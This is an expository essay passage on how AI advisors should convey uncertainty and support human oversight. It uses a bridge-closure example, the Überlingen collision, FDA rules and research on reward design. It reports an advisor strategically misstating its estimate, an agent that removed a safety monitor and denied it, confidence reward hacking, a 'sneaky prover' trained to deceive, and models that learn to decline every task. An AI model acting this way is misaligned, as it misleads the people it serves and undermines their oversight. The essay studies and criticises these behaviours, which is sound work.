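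For example, suppose the official and the advisor both expect repairs to take 20 days, but her personal AI would say 10. She gives the advisor's figure the same weight as her own and the personal AI's twice as much, and there is a 50% chance that she asks the personal AI. If the advisor says 20, she estimates 20 days if she doesn't ask it and 15 if she does. In the model, the advisor does best to say 24, which changes her estimates to 22 and 16. This reduces the average squared error from 12.5 to 10.

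*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also reports that a simpler version of this policy reduced average error in an experiment where 69 people made forecasts about municipal tasks. But the advisor in the example says 24 when it believes 20, and the decision-maker cannot check either number. If she found out, she would start correcting its figures, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. It would be better for the advisor to give its real estimate, ask whether she has consulted anyone else and explain why the answers differ.

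### An AI system that leaves the advice to a doctor

An advisor can also prepare the case and leave the recommendation to a professional. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested such a system, Google's g-AMIE. It asks patients about their symptoms by text but doesn't give them a diagnosis or suggest treatment. A second AI component checks each message and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice. The system then drafts a medical note and a message to the patient, and a physician can edit them, approve the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

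Patient actors performed each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold individual advice and write a note. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them, and other physicians rated the results.

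| Who spoke to the patient | Withheld individual advice | Leading diagnosis was right | Overall quality rated well after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 90.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% |
| Early-career physicians | 71.7% | 53.3% | 35.0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% | 63.3% | 43.3% |

Reviewing g-AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The comparison probably underrates the human clinicians, because they had no training in this unusual way of working and normally give patients advice during the consultation.

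Raters judged that the reviewing physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses better in about 7% of scenarios and worse in about 22%. This resembles the clear bridge cases, in which the reviewer overturned more right recommendations than wrong ones. Some of the apparent harm may come from physicians shortening the notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis.

The physicians were also not independent in the sense described above, because they saw g-AMIE's proposed diagnosis alongside the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues did not test a group that read the conversation before seeing the diagnosis, so the study does not show whether such reviewers would have caught more errors.

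A reviewer needs the original evidence. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A physician who received only the summary could not have noticed the omission, but the full conversation was on the same screen.

### "Consult a professional"

The physician who reviews g-AMIE's work receives a history, a proposed diagnosis and a decision to make, but a chatbot that says "consult a professional" leaves the user to work out which professional to see, how soon, and what to ask. Because that advice doesn't say how soon to act, the official could read it at six o'clock and reasonably book an engineer for Thursday.

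Chatbots now give such warnings less often. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and about 1% in 2025. Dropping blanket disclaimers does little harm, but a model that drops all its warnings will also fail to warn a patient who needs an ambulance.

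An advisor can refer too few people or too many. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) tested 23 online symptom checkers on 45 written cases. The checkers gave appropriate advice in 80% of emergencies and recommended care that was not urgent enough in the other 20%. When patients could safely have looked after themselves, only 33% of the advice was appropriate, and most of the rest sent them to a doctor needlessly. Those systems were much older than g-AMIE, but Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewing physicians often had to add a referral to more urgent care for both g-AMIE's patients and the human clinicians' patients.

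Needless referrals waste the engineer's fee and can make a town slower to respond to later warnings. If every warning comes with advice to call an engineer that night, and the engineer finds nothing on nine visits, the official may leave the tenth until morning.

### Writing the referral

In a good referral, the advisor names someone who can answer the question and has no stake in the answer. The advisor also words the question exactly, so that the decision-maker can act on the answer. For example, an official could ask an engineer, "Can the bridge carry school buses tomorrow?" If the official asked only whether the bridge is safe, the engineer might reply that no bridge is perfectly safe.

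Hospitals have a format for this kind of information called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). Vedadi and colleagues cite evidence that using it routinely makes patients safer. For an independent review, the advisor could send the situation and background immediately and hold back its assessment and recommendation until the engineer has reached her own. But it must tell her anything she needs to know to stay safe, even if doing so reveals what it suspects.

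The advisor might tell the official:

"Close the bridge now, then call the state highway department's on-call bridge engineer. She can be there by midnight, and you need her answer before the buses cross at seven. Don't use the company that installed the sensors, because one of its sensors may be at fault. Send her the message below with the files, but hold back my report until she has told you what she thinks.

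'Can this bridge carry school buses and loaded gravel lorries from seven tomorrow morning? If not, can it carry cars? Since last month, the strain in the third girder has risen compared with the second. The cause may be a damaged girder, a loose sensor or something else. We have closed the bridge, and you should treat it as unsafe until you have judged it yourself. I have attached the readings from every sensor, the drawings, the last inspection report and the maintenance log. Could you examine the steel as well as the readings, and tell me how likely your inspection would be to miss a serious crack?'

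The last request matters because an inspection that finds nothing may not justify reopening the bridge. Suppose the chance of a serious crack is 80% before the engineer arrives, and her inspection would find 90% of serious cracks and wrongly report a crack in 5% of sound girders. If she finds nothing, and has no other explanation for the readings, the chance of a serious crack is still about 30%. Given the losses the official stated, the bridge should stay closed. Reopening it to cars would be justified only if the inspection missed fewer than about 6% of serious cracks, and reopening it to lorries only if it missed fewer than about 1%. An engineer with only a torch might have to come back in daylight with better equipment.

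Once the engineer has given her view, the official should show her the advisor's report. If she and the advisor disagree, she can look again at what the advisor noticed, and may find a cause that neither had considered.

### If the official can reach no engineer

Suppose the on-call engineer is at another bridge 200 miles away, and nobody else answers. The official can still gain time for a review by keeping the bridge closed, which she could not do if a lorry were already on it. The advisor might write:

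"Nobody you can reach tonight can judge whether the girder is cracked. I recommend keeping the bridge closed, because the lack of a second opinion doesn't make a crack less likely."

"Ask the ambulance service to station a vehicle on the far side of the river, so fewer patients have to wait for the detour. Tell the school tonight that the buses will need another route. Then call the contractor who painted the girders in the spring and ask whether anyone moved the sensor. He can answer that, but don't ask him whether the bridge is safe.

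"You can also give the readings to another AI system without telling it what I concluded. If it agrees with me, that adds little evidence, because we may be making the same mistake. If it disagrees, I'd like to see its reasons, but I don't recommend reopening the bridge based only on its answer."

"I recommend calling the highway department again at eight tomorrow and asking for the earliest inspection. If they offer a date more than two days away, I will help you find a private engineer and compare the cost of hiring one with the cost of waiting. Until someone has inspected the girder, I suggest telling people that you closed the bridge as a precaution, on advice that no engineer has reviewed."

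A longer closure causes a greater loss, but the official can probably accept the delay. She put the loss from closing a sound bridge at 20. If the chance of a crack is 80% and her other figures stay the same, closing remains better than a lorry ban until that loss reaches 245.

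## Relying on the advisor's tested record when there is no time to check

The official had an evening to find an engineer. If the advisor detects a serious fault when a loaded lorry is 200 metres from the bridge, nobody can inspect a sensor or get a second opinion before the lorry arrives. People can rely on such a warning only if someone has already tested the advisor and decided which of its warnings to obey at once. Airlines have relied on this kind of warning system since the 1990s, and a collision in 2002 showed the danger of leaving that decision unclear.

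### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a system called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. It first warns the crew about traffic and then, if a collision still threatens, advises a climb or a descent. Its design assumes that the pilot will respond within five seconds. When both aircraft carry the system, the units coordinate so that one crew is advised to climb and the other to descend.

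On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was also guiding a third aircraft from a second workstation, his telephone lines were not working, and maintenance work had disabled a visual collision alarm without his knowledge. The German accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

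| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb, just as it began to descend, and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advice to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction and then gave the wrong position for the Boeing |
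| 22 | TCAS advised the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their descent, but the controller did not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot again pointed this out |

The Boeing's captain had begun to descend about two seconds after TCAS advised it. Both aircraft were still descending when they collided near Überlingen, and all 71 people aboard died.

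The Tupolev's crew had reasons to obey the controller. Their airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice, but it also described air traffic control as the main way to avoid collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, and international procedures left the choice to the pilot. The pilots had passed a course on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator. The BFU believes they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

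### Deciding in advance whom to obey

The Tupolev's crew could not resolve the conflict by sight. They could see the Boeing's lights but could not judge its height in the dark, and the aircraft were closing at about 365 metres per second. The controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so it did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. The BFU accepts that in principle a pilot should have the final decision, but points out that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS.

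Another reason to follow TCAS, regardless of who has the better information, is that each crew's advice is safe only if the other crew follows its own. If each crew independently obeyed 90% of the time, both would obey in only 81% of encounters. A pilot who overrules the system on his own judgment also makes the other crew's advice less safe.

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless it is too dangerous to comply. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has since adopted such a rule.

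TCAS can still fail despite the rule. The version in both aircraft could reverse its advice if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft that would now be told to climb was more than 100 feet above the other. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost level with each other, so TCAS never reversed its advice. Tests in which every pilot obeys would not reveal this weakness.

The town could make a similar rule for its bridge. Suppose it installs traffic lights that the advisor can turn red, and the official has to decide whether drivers must always obey them. Stopping traffic for ten minutes might cause a loss of 1 if the bridge is sound, compared with 180 for letting a lorry onto a cracked one. Stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of a serious crack is above 1/181, or about 0.6%, so even an advisor with a modest record is worth obeying when it stops traffic. It would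 need a far better record before anyone let it overrule an engineer who had closed the bridge. Pilots have no option as safe as stopping, since climbing and descending can both be fatal, so TCAS has to be more reliable than the traffic lights.

### Urgent medical advice in US law

American law similarly distinguishes advice that a professional can check from advice that needs outside scrutiny. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016, the law has excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

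First, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. Second, it must work with medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines. Third, it must support a health care professional's decision. Fourth, it must be intended to let this professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device under the FDA's oversight, although the agency chooses not to enforce the requirements for some low-risk products.

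According to the January 2026 guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA adds that people over-rely on automated suggestions more when they have to act urgently. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for certain software that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke, but it would still oversee the same software if the prediction covered the next 24 hours.

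The FDA's guidance doesn't say how urgent a decision must be to count as time-critical. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the 2022 version didn't specify this either. That version discussed the time limit under the third criterion, but Covington considers the agency's overall approach unchanged.

Under this approach, the exclusion covers only software for professionals, so advice for a patient is not exempt, however much time the patient has. This fits the official's situation, since an extra week would not teach her to read strain gauges. But the law may rest on too optimistic a view of professionals. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled even doctors trained to evaluate AI output. Software can give a doctor everything she needs to review its advice without making her more likely to do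 so.

FDA oversight also doesn't prove that a product is accurate. Some devices need no review before they go on sale, so a hospital should still ask what testing a product has had.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Someone has to choose the advisor before the emergency, and that person may be a layperson too. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, assessments by people who judge expertise (including degrees and licences), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about human experts, and some of this evidence is less useful for judging an AI system.

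Goldman suggests that a novice who cannot follow an argument may still learn something from how well each expert answers objections. This is a poor way to judge a language model, because the model can answer almost any objection instantly and fluently whether or not it is right. An engineer with a ready answer to every question might reasonably impress the official, but she should expect ready answers from any AI system.

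Agreement between experts is useful only if the second expert would be less likely to agree when the first was wrong. Goldman's measure of this is a ratio:

chance that the second agrees if the first is right / chance that the second agrees if the first is wrong

A disciple who repeats whatever his teacher says has a 100% chance of agreeing whether the teacher is right or wrong. The ratio of those two chances is 1, so his agreement adds no evidence that the teacher is right. The ratio for a second AI system is also close to 1 if it shares most of the advisor's errors.

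Assessments by other people are more practical. The official cannot test a bridge advisor herself, but she can ask whether the state highway department has tested it. She should be careful about interpreting an AI's exam results as she would a person's. An engineer who passes a licensing exam has usually also learned to notice when a sensor is hanging off a girder, but an AI system could pass the same exam without being able to do that.

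The official can also ask about conflicts of interest, such as whether the company that makes the advisor earns money from repairs. But an AI system can have a bias from its training that serves nobody's interests, and she would not find that bias in the company's accounts.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. They are easier to collect for an AI system than for a person, because testers can give the system thousands of past cases in a day. The results only count if it didn't see the answers in training.

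One objection to all five is that using them takes some expertise. If an advisor judged 98% of steel bridges correctly, a layperson may not realise that this is weak evidence of how well it judges concrete ones. So besides the results, the official needs a tester she trusts to tell her which of them apply to her bridge.

### Testing a recommendation without knowing the answer

Some advisors have no track record because nobody ever learns the right answers. For these cases, Vardi and Sedoc proposed in September 2026 that users consider a recommendation's "epistemic warrant", meaning the range of circumstances in which there is support for it. They estimate this by asking an AI system variations of the same question and checking whether its recommendation changes. Suppose the question is whether to close a road bridge with certain strain readings or keep it open:

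| Tier | What the tester does | Example | Category if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repeats the question | Asks it ten more times | No warrant |
| 1 | Rewords the question | Puts "keep open" before "close" | No warrant |
| 2 | Makes the situation more specific | Adds that the night is freezing | Conditional warrant |
| 3 | Makes it broader or moves to a related situation | Asks about a footbridge | Basic warrant |

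A recommendation that survives all four tiers gets "strong warrant". Advice that changes at tier 2 wasn't necessarily wrong, but the official can use the change to see what she needs to find out. For example, if the advisor recommends closure in general but not on freezing nights, she should check the temperature.

Vardi and Sedoc first asked 18 people whether the variations were of the intended kinds. For 23 of the 24 variations, most said yes. They then tested the six models on 40 questions with expected categories that experts had written or reviewed. Five models tended to give higher categories to questions with higher expected categories, but even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the exact category only 60% of the time.

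The categories also captured inconsistency that stated confidence did not. Two models gave answers with a stated confidence of 100% on whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but their answers changed when the same question was repeated.

In another test, the researchers compared the categories with people's answers to 100 everyday questions. People tended to agree with one another more on questions where the models' recommendations had stronger warrant, a relationship that was statistically significant for six of seven models. But agreement among people does not measure accuracy. Participants split 12 to 10 on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, although both Claude models' answers survived every tier.

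A stable recommendation can still be wrong, because an advisor that mistakes a loose sensor for a crack may do so in every version of the question. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything. Testers can also try only some variations and may leave out the one that would have changed the answer.

The less often wrong recommendations are stable, the more stability should reassure the official. Suppose the advisor is right 80% of the time, and 90% of its right recommendations pass all the tests. If 60% of its wrong ones also pass, a recommendation that passes is about 86% likely to be right. If 90% of the wrong ones pass, the figure stays at 80%. Measuring how often wrong recommendations pass requires cases with known answers, which these tests were meant to do without.

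The full set of tests takes about 30 extra questions per recommendation, so it suits advice that someone can prepare in advance. A town could test its emergency plan this way, but there would be no time to test a warning about an approaching lorry.

### What a track record can miss

An advisor's overall accuracy can hide poor performance in emergencies. Suppose an advisor had judged 99% of 950 routine cases correctly, but only 60% of 50 urgent ones. Its overall accuracy would be 97%. An official who planned to obey it in emergencies would need to know the 60% figure.

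Some cases may be unlike any in the record. A lorry might hit the bridge and bend a girder in a way the advisor has never encountered, and its results on fatigue cracks would be weak evidence of its accuracy on that damage. The advisor can reduce this risk if it can recognise unfamiliar readings and has a safe response to them, such as turning the lights red until someone inspects the bridge. TCAS had no such response when one crew followed its advice and the other did not.

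The advisor itself can also change. If its maker replaces the underlying model, the official may still see the same name and screen, but the old record is only indirect evidence about the new version. New sensors or different instructions to the model can have a similar effect. Even if the new version judges all of its first 20 test cases correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

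The maker can't rely on users to notice a change for the worse, since few participants in the heart-sound experiment mentioned one without prompting. It would be safer for the maker to announce every change and rerun a fixed set of past cases first. The maker should also keep the old version available until the new one has passed. Models can become unavailable quickly, as happened with two that Vardi and Sedoc used, which were no longer available to them by the time they ran another part of the same study.

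We can learn least about rare disasters from an advisor's record. If an advisor has handled *n* independent emergencies without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 such emergencies, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 would take about 30,000 emergencies without a failure, more than any town or state will have. Simulations can supply many more cases, but only of the failures that someone thought to simulate.

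A record that contains only alarms leaves out any cracked bridges the advisor missed, so it should also include inspections of bridges the advisor considered sound.

### What the advisor should disclose

The advisor should describe its record when the official is deciding whether to rely on it, well before any emergency. A useful starting point is the FDA's recommendations for medical software, which include describing the data behind the software and the results of studies that tested it, so that a doctor can see whether it is untested or unreliable for patients like hers. The software should also identify missing or corrupted data in the case at hand and put the most relevant information first.

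For the bridge, the advisor might write in the spring:

"If I turn the lights red, traffic should stay off the bridge until someone has examined it. Green lights do not prove the bridge is safe."

"The state highway department tested my current version on 400 bridges that engineers had inspected. I warned about 38 of the 40 with serious cracks and missed two. With so few cracked bridges in the test, my true miss rate could be as high as 17%. I also gave false warnings for 27 of the 360 sound bridges.

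"Only six of the 400 had girders like yours. None had been hit by a vehicle, so nobody knows how accurate I would be after a crash. If my software or your sensors change, the department would need to repeat the test before you could rely on these figures. You can get the full results from the department."

The advisor reports misses and false warnings separately because a single figure could mislead the official. In the test, 38 of its 65 warnings were right, or 58%, but one in ten of the bridges tested was cracked. If only one in 100 of the bridges it monitors is cracked, about 11% of its warnings will be right. The official should still act on them, since an 11% chance of a crack is far above the 0.6% at which stopping traffic becomes worthwhile, but she should expect most of them to be false. Otherwise, she might conclude after three false warnings that the advisor is broken and switch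 it off.

She should also confirm the figures with the highway department, because an advisor can misstate its record as easily as its confidence. She has all spring to do so, but when a lorry is 200 metres away, the advisor should just turn the lights red.

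## Training an advisor to act this way

An advisor is unlikely to decline, admit doubt or point out its own possible mistakes unless its developer trains it to. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long description of how they want their models to behave, and both companies ask for much of what the official needs.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) asks the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to admit when it doesn't know something. Like a good professional, Claude should know the limits of its expertise and be honest about what it did. Anthropic adds that Claude may need to take active steps to help people oversee its work, because it works so quickly. Anthropic also accepts that people will rely on Claude for things they can't check, as they rely on an encyclopedia, but considers this healthy only if their trust depends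 on how reliable the source is.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In August 2026, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). On October 29, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

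*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that allows the model to raise consequences people may have missed, but not to treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. So if the advisor expects the official to regret leaving the bridge open, it should tell her why and let her decide. Under a new section on oversight, the model should also stay correctable and make errors and risks visible, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026).

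Publishing a description of how a model should behave doesn't make the model follow it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

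The first Model Spec, in 2024, ranked a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Much of the research on training advisors tries to turn a ranking like this into rewards.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

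Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of a reward if it names a random day, and no chance if it admits it doesn't know. Most popular benchmarks score answers this way, so a developer who trains a model to admit ignorance may see the model's scores fall. A bridge advisor trained with such rewards would always name a cause for the strain readings, even when it had little evidence.

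The simplest remedy is to give some reward for declining. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns *c* and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, then

expected reward for answering = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

expected reward for declining = *c*

Answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when *p* is greater than *c*. Kalai and colleagues propose an equivalent rule, which *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence above which the model should answer. If *t* is 80%, a wrong answer loses 4 points.

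This reward applies Chow's rule, so *c* should match how often the person would be right alone, such as 0.7 for the official and 0.9 for the engineer. A developer who uses one value for everyone will train the advisor to speak too often to some people and too rarely to others.

### When a model learns to decline every time

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that models rewarded for declining often stopped trying to solve problems at all when trained with standard methods.

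Suppose a model is right 20% of the time early in training, and the reward for declining, *c*, is 0.4. Answering earns only 0.2 on average, so training makes the model decline more often, until it declines on nearly every attempt. Training works by comparing attempts that earned different rewards, and now almost all of them earn the same. The model therefore learns almost nothing more, even though it might have reached 60% accuracy with more practice at answering.

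Arora and colleagues first showed this with a small network that had to solve a maze within 50 steps or retreat to an easy-to-reach safe square. Trained with one standard method, the network almost never retreated when *c* was 0.1, and always retreated when *c* was 0.3 or more. At 0.2, it solved some mazes but soon stopped improving.

Their alternative, GracefulRL, trains the model to maximise

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(1 − chance of error)

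The logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number, so the model loses a great deal if success becomes rare. Each success therefore counts for more when there are fewer of them. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and the model makes 100 attempts at a problem, none of them wrong. If one succeeds and the rest decline, the success gets 0.6 more weight than each of the others. If 50 succeed, each gets 0.012 more. A single success influences the model as much as 50 would together, whereas with the plain reward it would have a fiftieth of the influence. The method still can't learn from successes that never happen, which may be why it worked better when the model made more attempts at each problem.

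The new objective also changes what the model should do on hard problems. Suppose it has a 10% chance (*p* = 0.1) of solving one and can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. With the plain reward and a *c* of 0.8, it should always decline. With the new objective, its best policy is to answer (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time, or about 22%. This would be a poor policy for a bridge advisor, because the official could keep asking until it gave her a recommendation.

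Arora and colleagues tested the method on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with several values of *c*, and added a one-sentence instruction to each problem about how cautious to be. When *c* was 0, the instruction was to always attempt an answer, and 79.1% of the model's answers were wrong. When *c* was 0.8, the instruction was to avoid guessing, and the model was wrong 8.9% of the time, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

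These figures imply that the cautious model declined on at least 73% of attempts, and that at most about two thirds of its answers were right. With a *c* of 0.8, it should have answered only when it was more than 80% likely to be right, so it was still guessing too often. But it had stopped giving most of its wrong answers while keeping nearly all of its right ones. Its written reasoning sometimes included a reason for declining, such as a mistake it had found or a technique it couldn't recall.

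Because a sentence sets the advisor's level of caution, a developer could also make it more cautious with the engineer than with the official without training two models. Arora and colleagues didn't test this with users, and the advisor would still need to estimate how well each person would decide alone.

Rewarding a safe alternative can even make a model more successful. In the game Minesweeper, a player uncovers squares on a grid and loses by hitting a mine. Arora and colleagues gave a model half the reward for avoiding every mine without finishing the puzzle. It solved 77.4% of puzzles and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model rewarded only for finishing. The second model made most of its errors late in the game, when it was unlikely to finish by playing safely and could not lose any reward by guessing. An advisor rewarded only for a finished bridge report has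 a similar reason to invent the last few readings instead of reporting that they are missing.

### Rewarding honest confidence

An advisor that declines gives the official no indication of how close it came to answering. A developer can instead train it to answer every time and state its confidence. Damani and colleagues did this in 2025 by subtracting the Brier score from the usual reward, as Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, explain. If the model has a chance *p* of being right and states a confidence *q*, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². The average is

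*p*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*p* − *q*)²

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 80%, its average reward is 0.64 for saying 80%, 0.60 for saying 100% and 0.55 for saying 50%. A model that states its true chance gets *p*² on average, which rises with *p*, so it also maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

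The reward for being right is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they showed that models learn to do it. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), with different rewards to answer questions about a set of documents, some of which the researchers had removed:

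| Reward | Right on easy questions | Right on medium questions | Right on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| The same, minus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| The same, minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus the Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If a developer doubles the Brier score to put more emphasis on honesty, an honest model earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, where *p* is its chance of being right. This is negative when *p* is below 50%. For example, the model loses an average of 0.12 on a question it has a 30% chance of getting right, and could avoid this by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. This explains why accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions. Tan and colleagues proved that the reward is safe if the developer subtracts the Brier score no more than once.

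A flawed reward doesn't always do much harm. The doubled Brier score barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. A developer who tested only the first set would have thought the reward was safe.

Even when a model would do best by always stating its true chance of being right, the choice of reward can affect how confident it becomes. Some such rewards penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others do the reverse. This difference matters because training is imperfect. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards that were more lenient towards overconfidence tended to produce more overconfident models. Rewarding only right answers produced the most overconfidence.

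In the bridge example, the developer should use the Brier score to grade the advisor's stated chance of a crack, not its confidence in its recommendation. An inspection can show whether the girder was cracked, regardless of what the town would lose from each mistake. Whether closing the bridge is the best choice depends on those losses, which the advisor may not know during training.

The same method can train a model to give several possible explanations, each with its own probability. Puri and colleagues had a model list three diagnoses for each patient in a medical dataset, such as tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. Its lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 when a model trained to give one diagnosis answered three times. However, its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-diagnosis model. A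 list could still be more useful to the official, since she can read "cracked girder, 80%; loose sensor, 13%" and know what to look for with her torch.

Whether to train an advisor to decline or to state its confidence depends partly on who will use it. Arora and colleagues compared their model with one trained on the Brier score, which declined whenever its confidence fell below a cut-off. Their model gave more right answers for the same number of wrong ones. But someone who receives a probability can apply her own cut-off, which she can't do if the advisor has already declined.

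### Training a model to write checkable answers

A developer can also train the advisor's explanations. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, set up a contest over school mathematics problems. A helpful prover earned rewards for right answers, and a sneaky prover for wrong ones, when a smaller model, the verifier, rated them as convincing. The verifier was trained on the correct answers to tell right answers from wrong ones.

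Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, so the helpful prover had to write solutions that the sneaky one couldn't easily imitate. People working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only models had taken part in the training. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also produced a model that was good at deceiving people, which the developer had to keep away from users.

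The helpful prover became less accurate as well. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a legibility tax. If the official could catch none of the more accurate model's errors, 20 of every 100 answers would mislead her. The helpful prover would make about 40 errors in 100 answers, and she would have to catch more than half of them to be misled less often.

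Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer. It got more reward for a more convincing solution if the answer was right, but lost reward if it made a wrong answer unusually convincing. A sneaky version of the translator again tried to fool the verifier.

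The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in the ordinary contest. Part of that gap may be because Kim and Lee's prover in the ordinary contest couldn't reason before writing its proof. They used old, small models, and though they observed that the translated solutions were shorter and better organised, they didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

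The translator also had to match only the solver's answer, not its reasoning, so it could justify closing the bridge with an argument unrelated to the solver's reasons. The official could still use that argument if it gave her something to test.

### Training against a simulated listener

Even a model that can usually tell when it is wrong may sound equally sure every time. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on how a listener would react to their wording. A speaker model answered each trivia question in several ways, and a second model played a listener who accepted or rejected each answer. Training favoured versions that led the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

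The speaker model learned to hedge when it was likely to be wrong, and to sound authoritative or add details when it was likely to be right. In a test, human listeners accepted 47% fewer wrong answers than before and about as many right ones. The model also began to say "I don't know" more often, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so.

Hedging worked better here than in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, probably because their AI system could barely distinguish its right choices from its wrong ones. Listener training can improve how a model expresses uncertainty, but that won't help if the bridge advisor can't distinguish a cracked girder from a loose sensor.

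The simulated listener also has to resemble the person the advisor will talk to. A listener that understands engineering might reject a bad argument about metal fatigue that the official would accept. The advisor would then learn that such arguments do little harm. A developer could reduce this problem by limiting the listener to what the official would know and checking its reactions against those of real officials.

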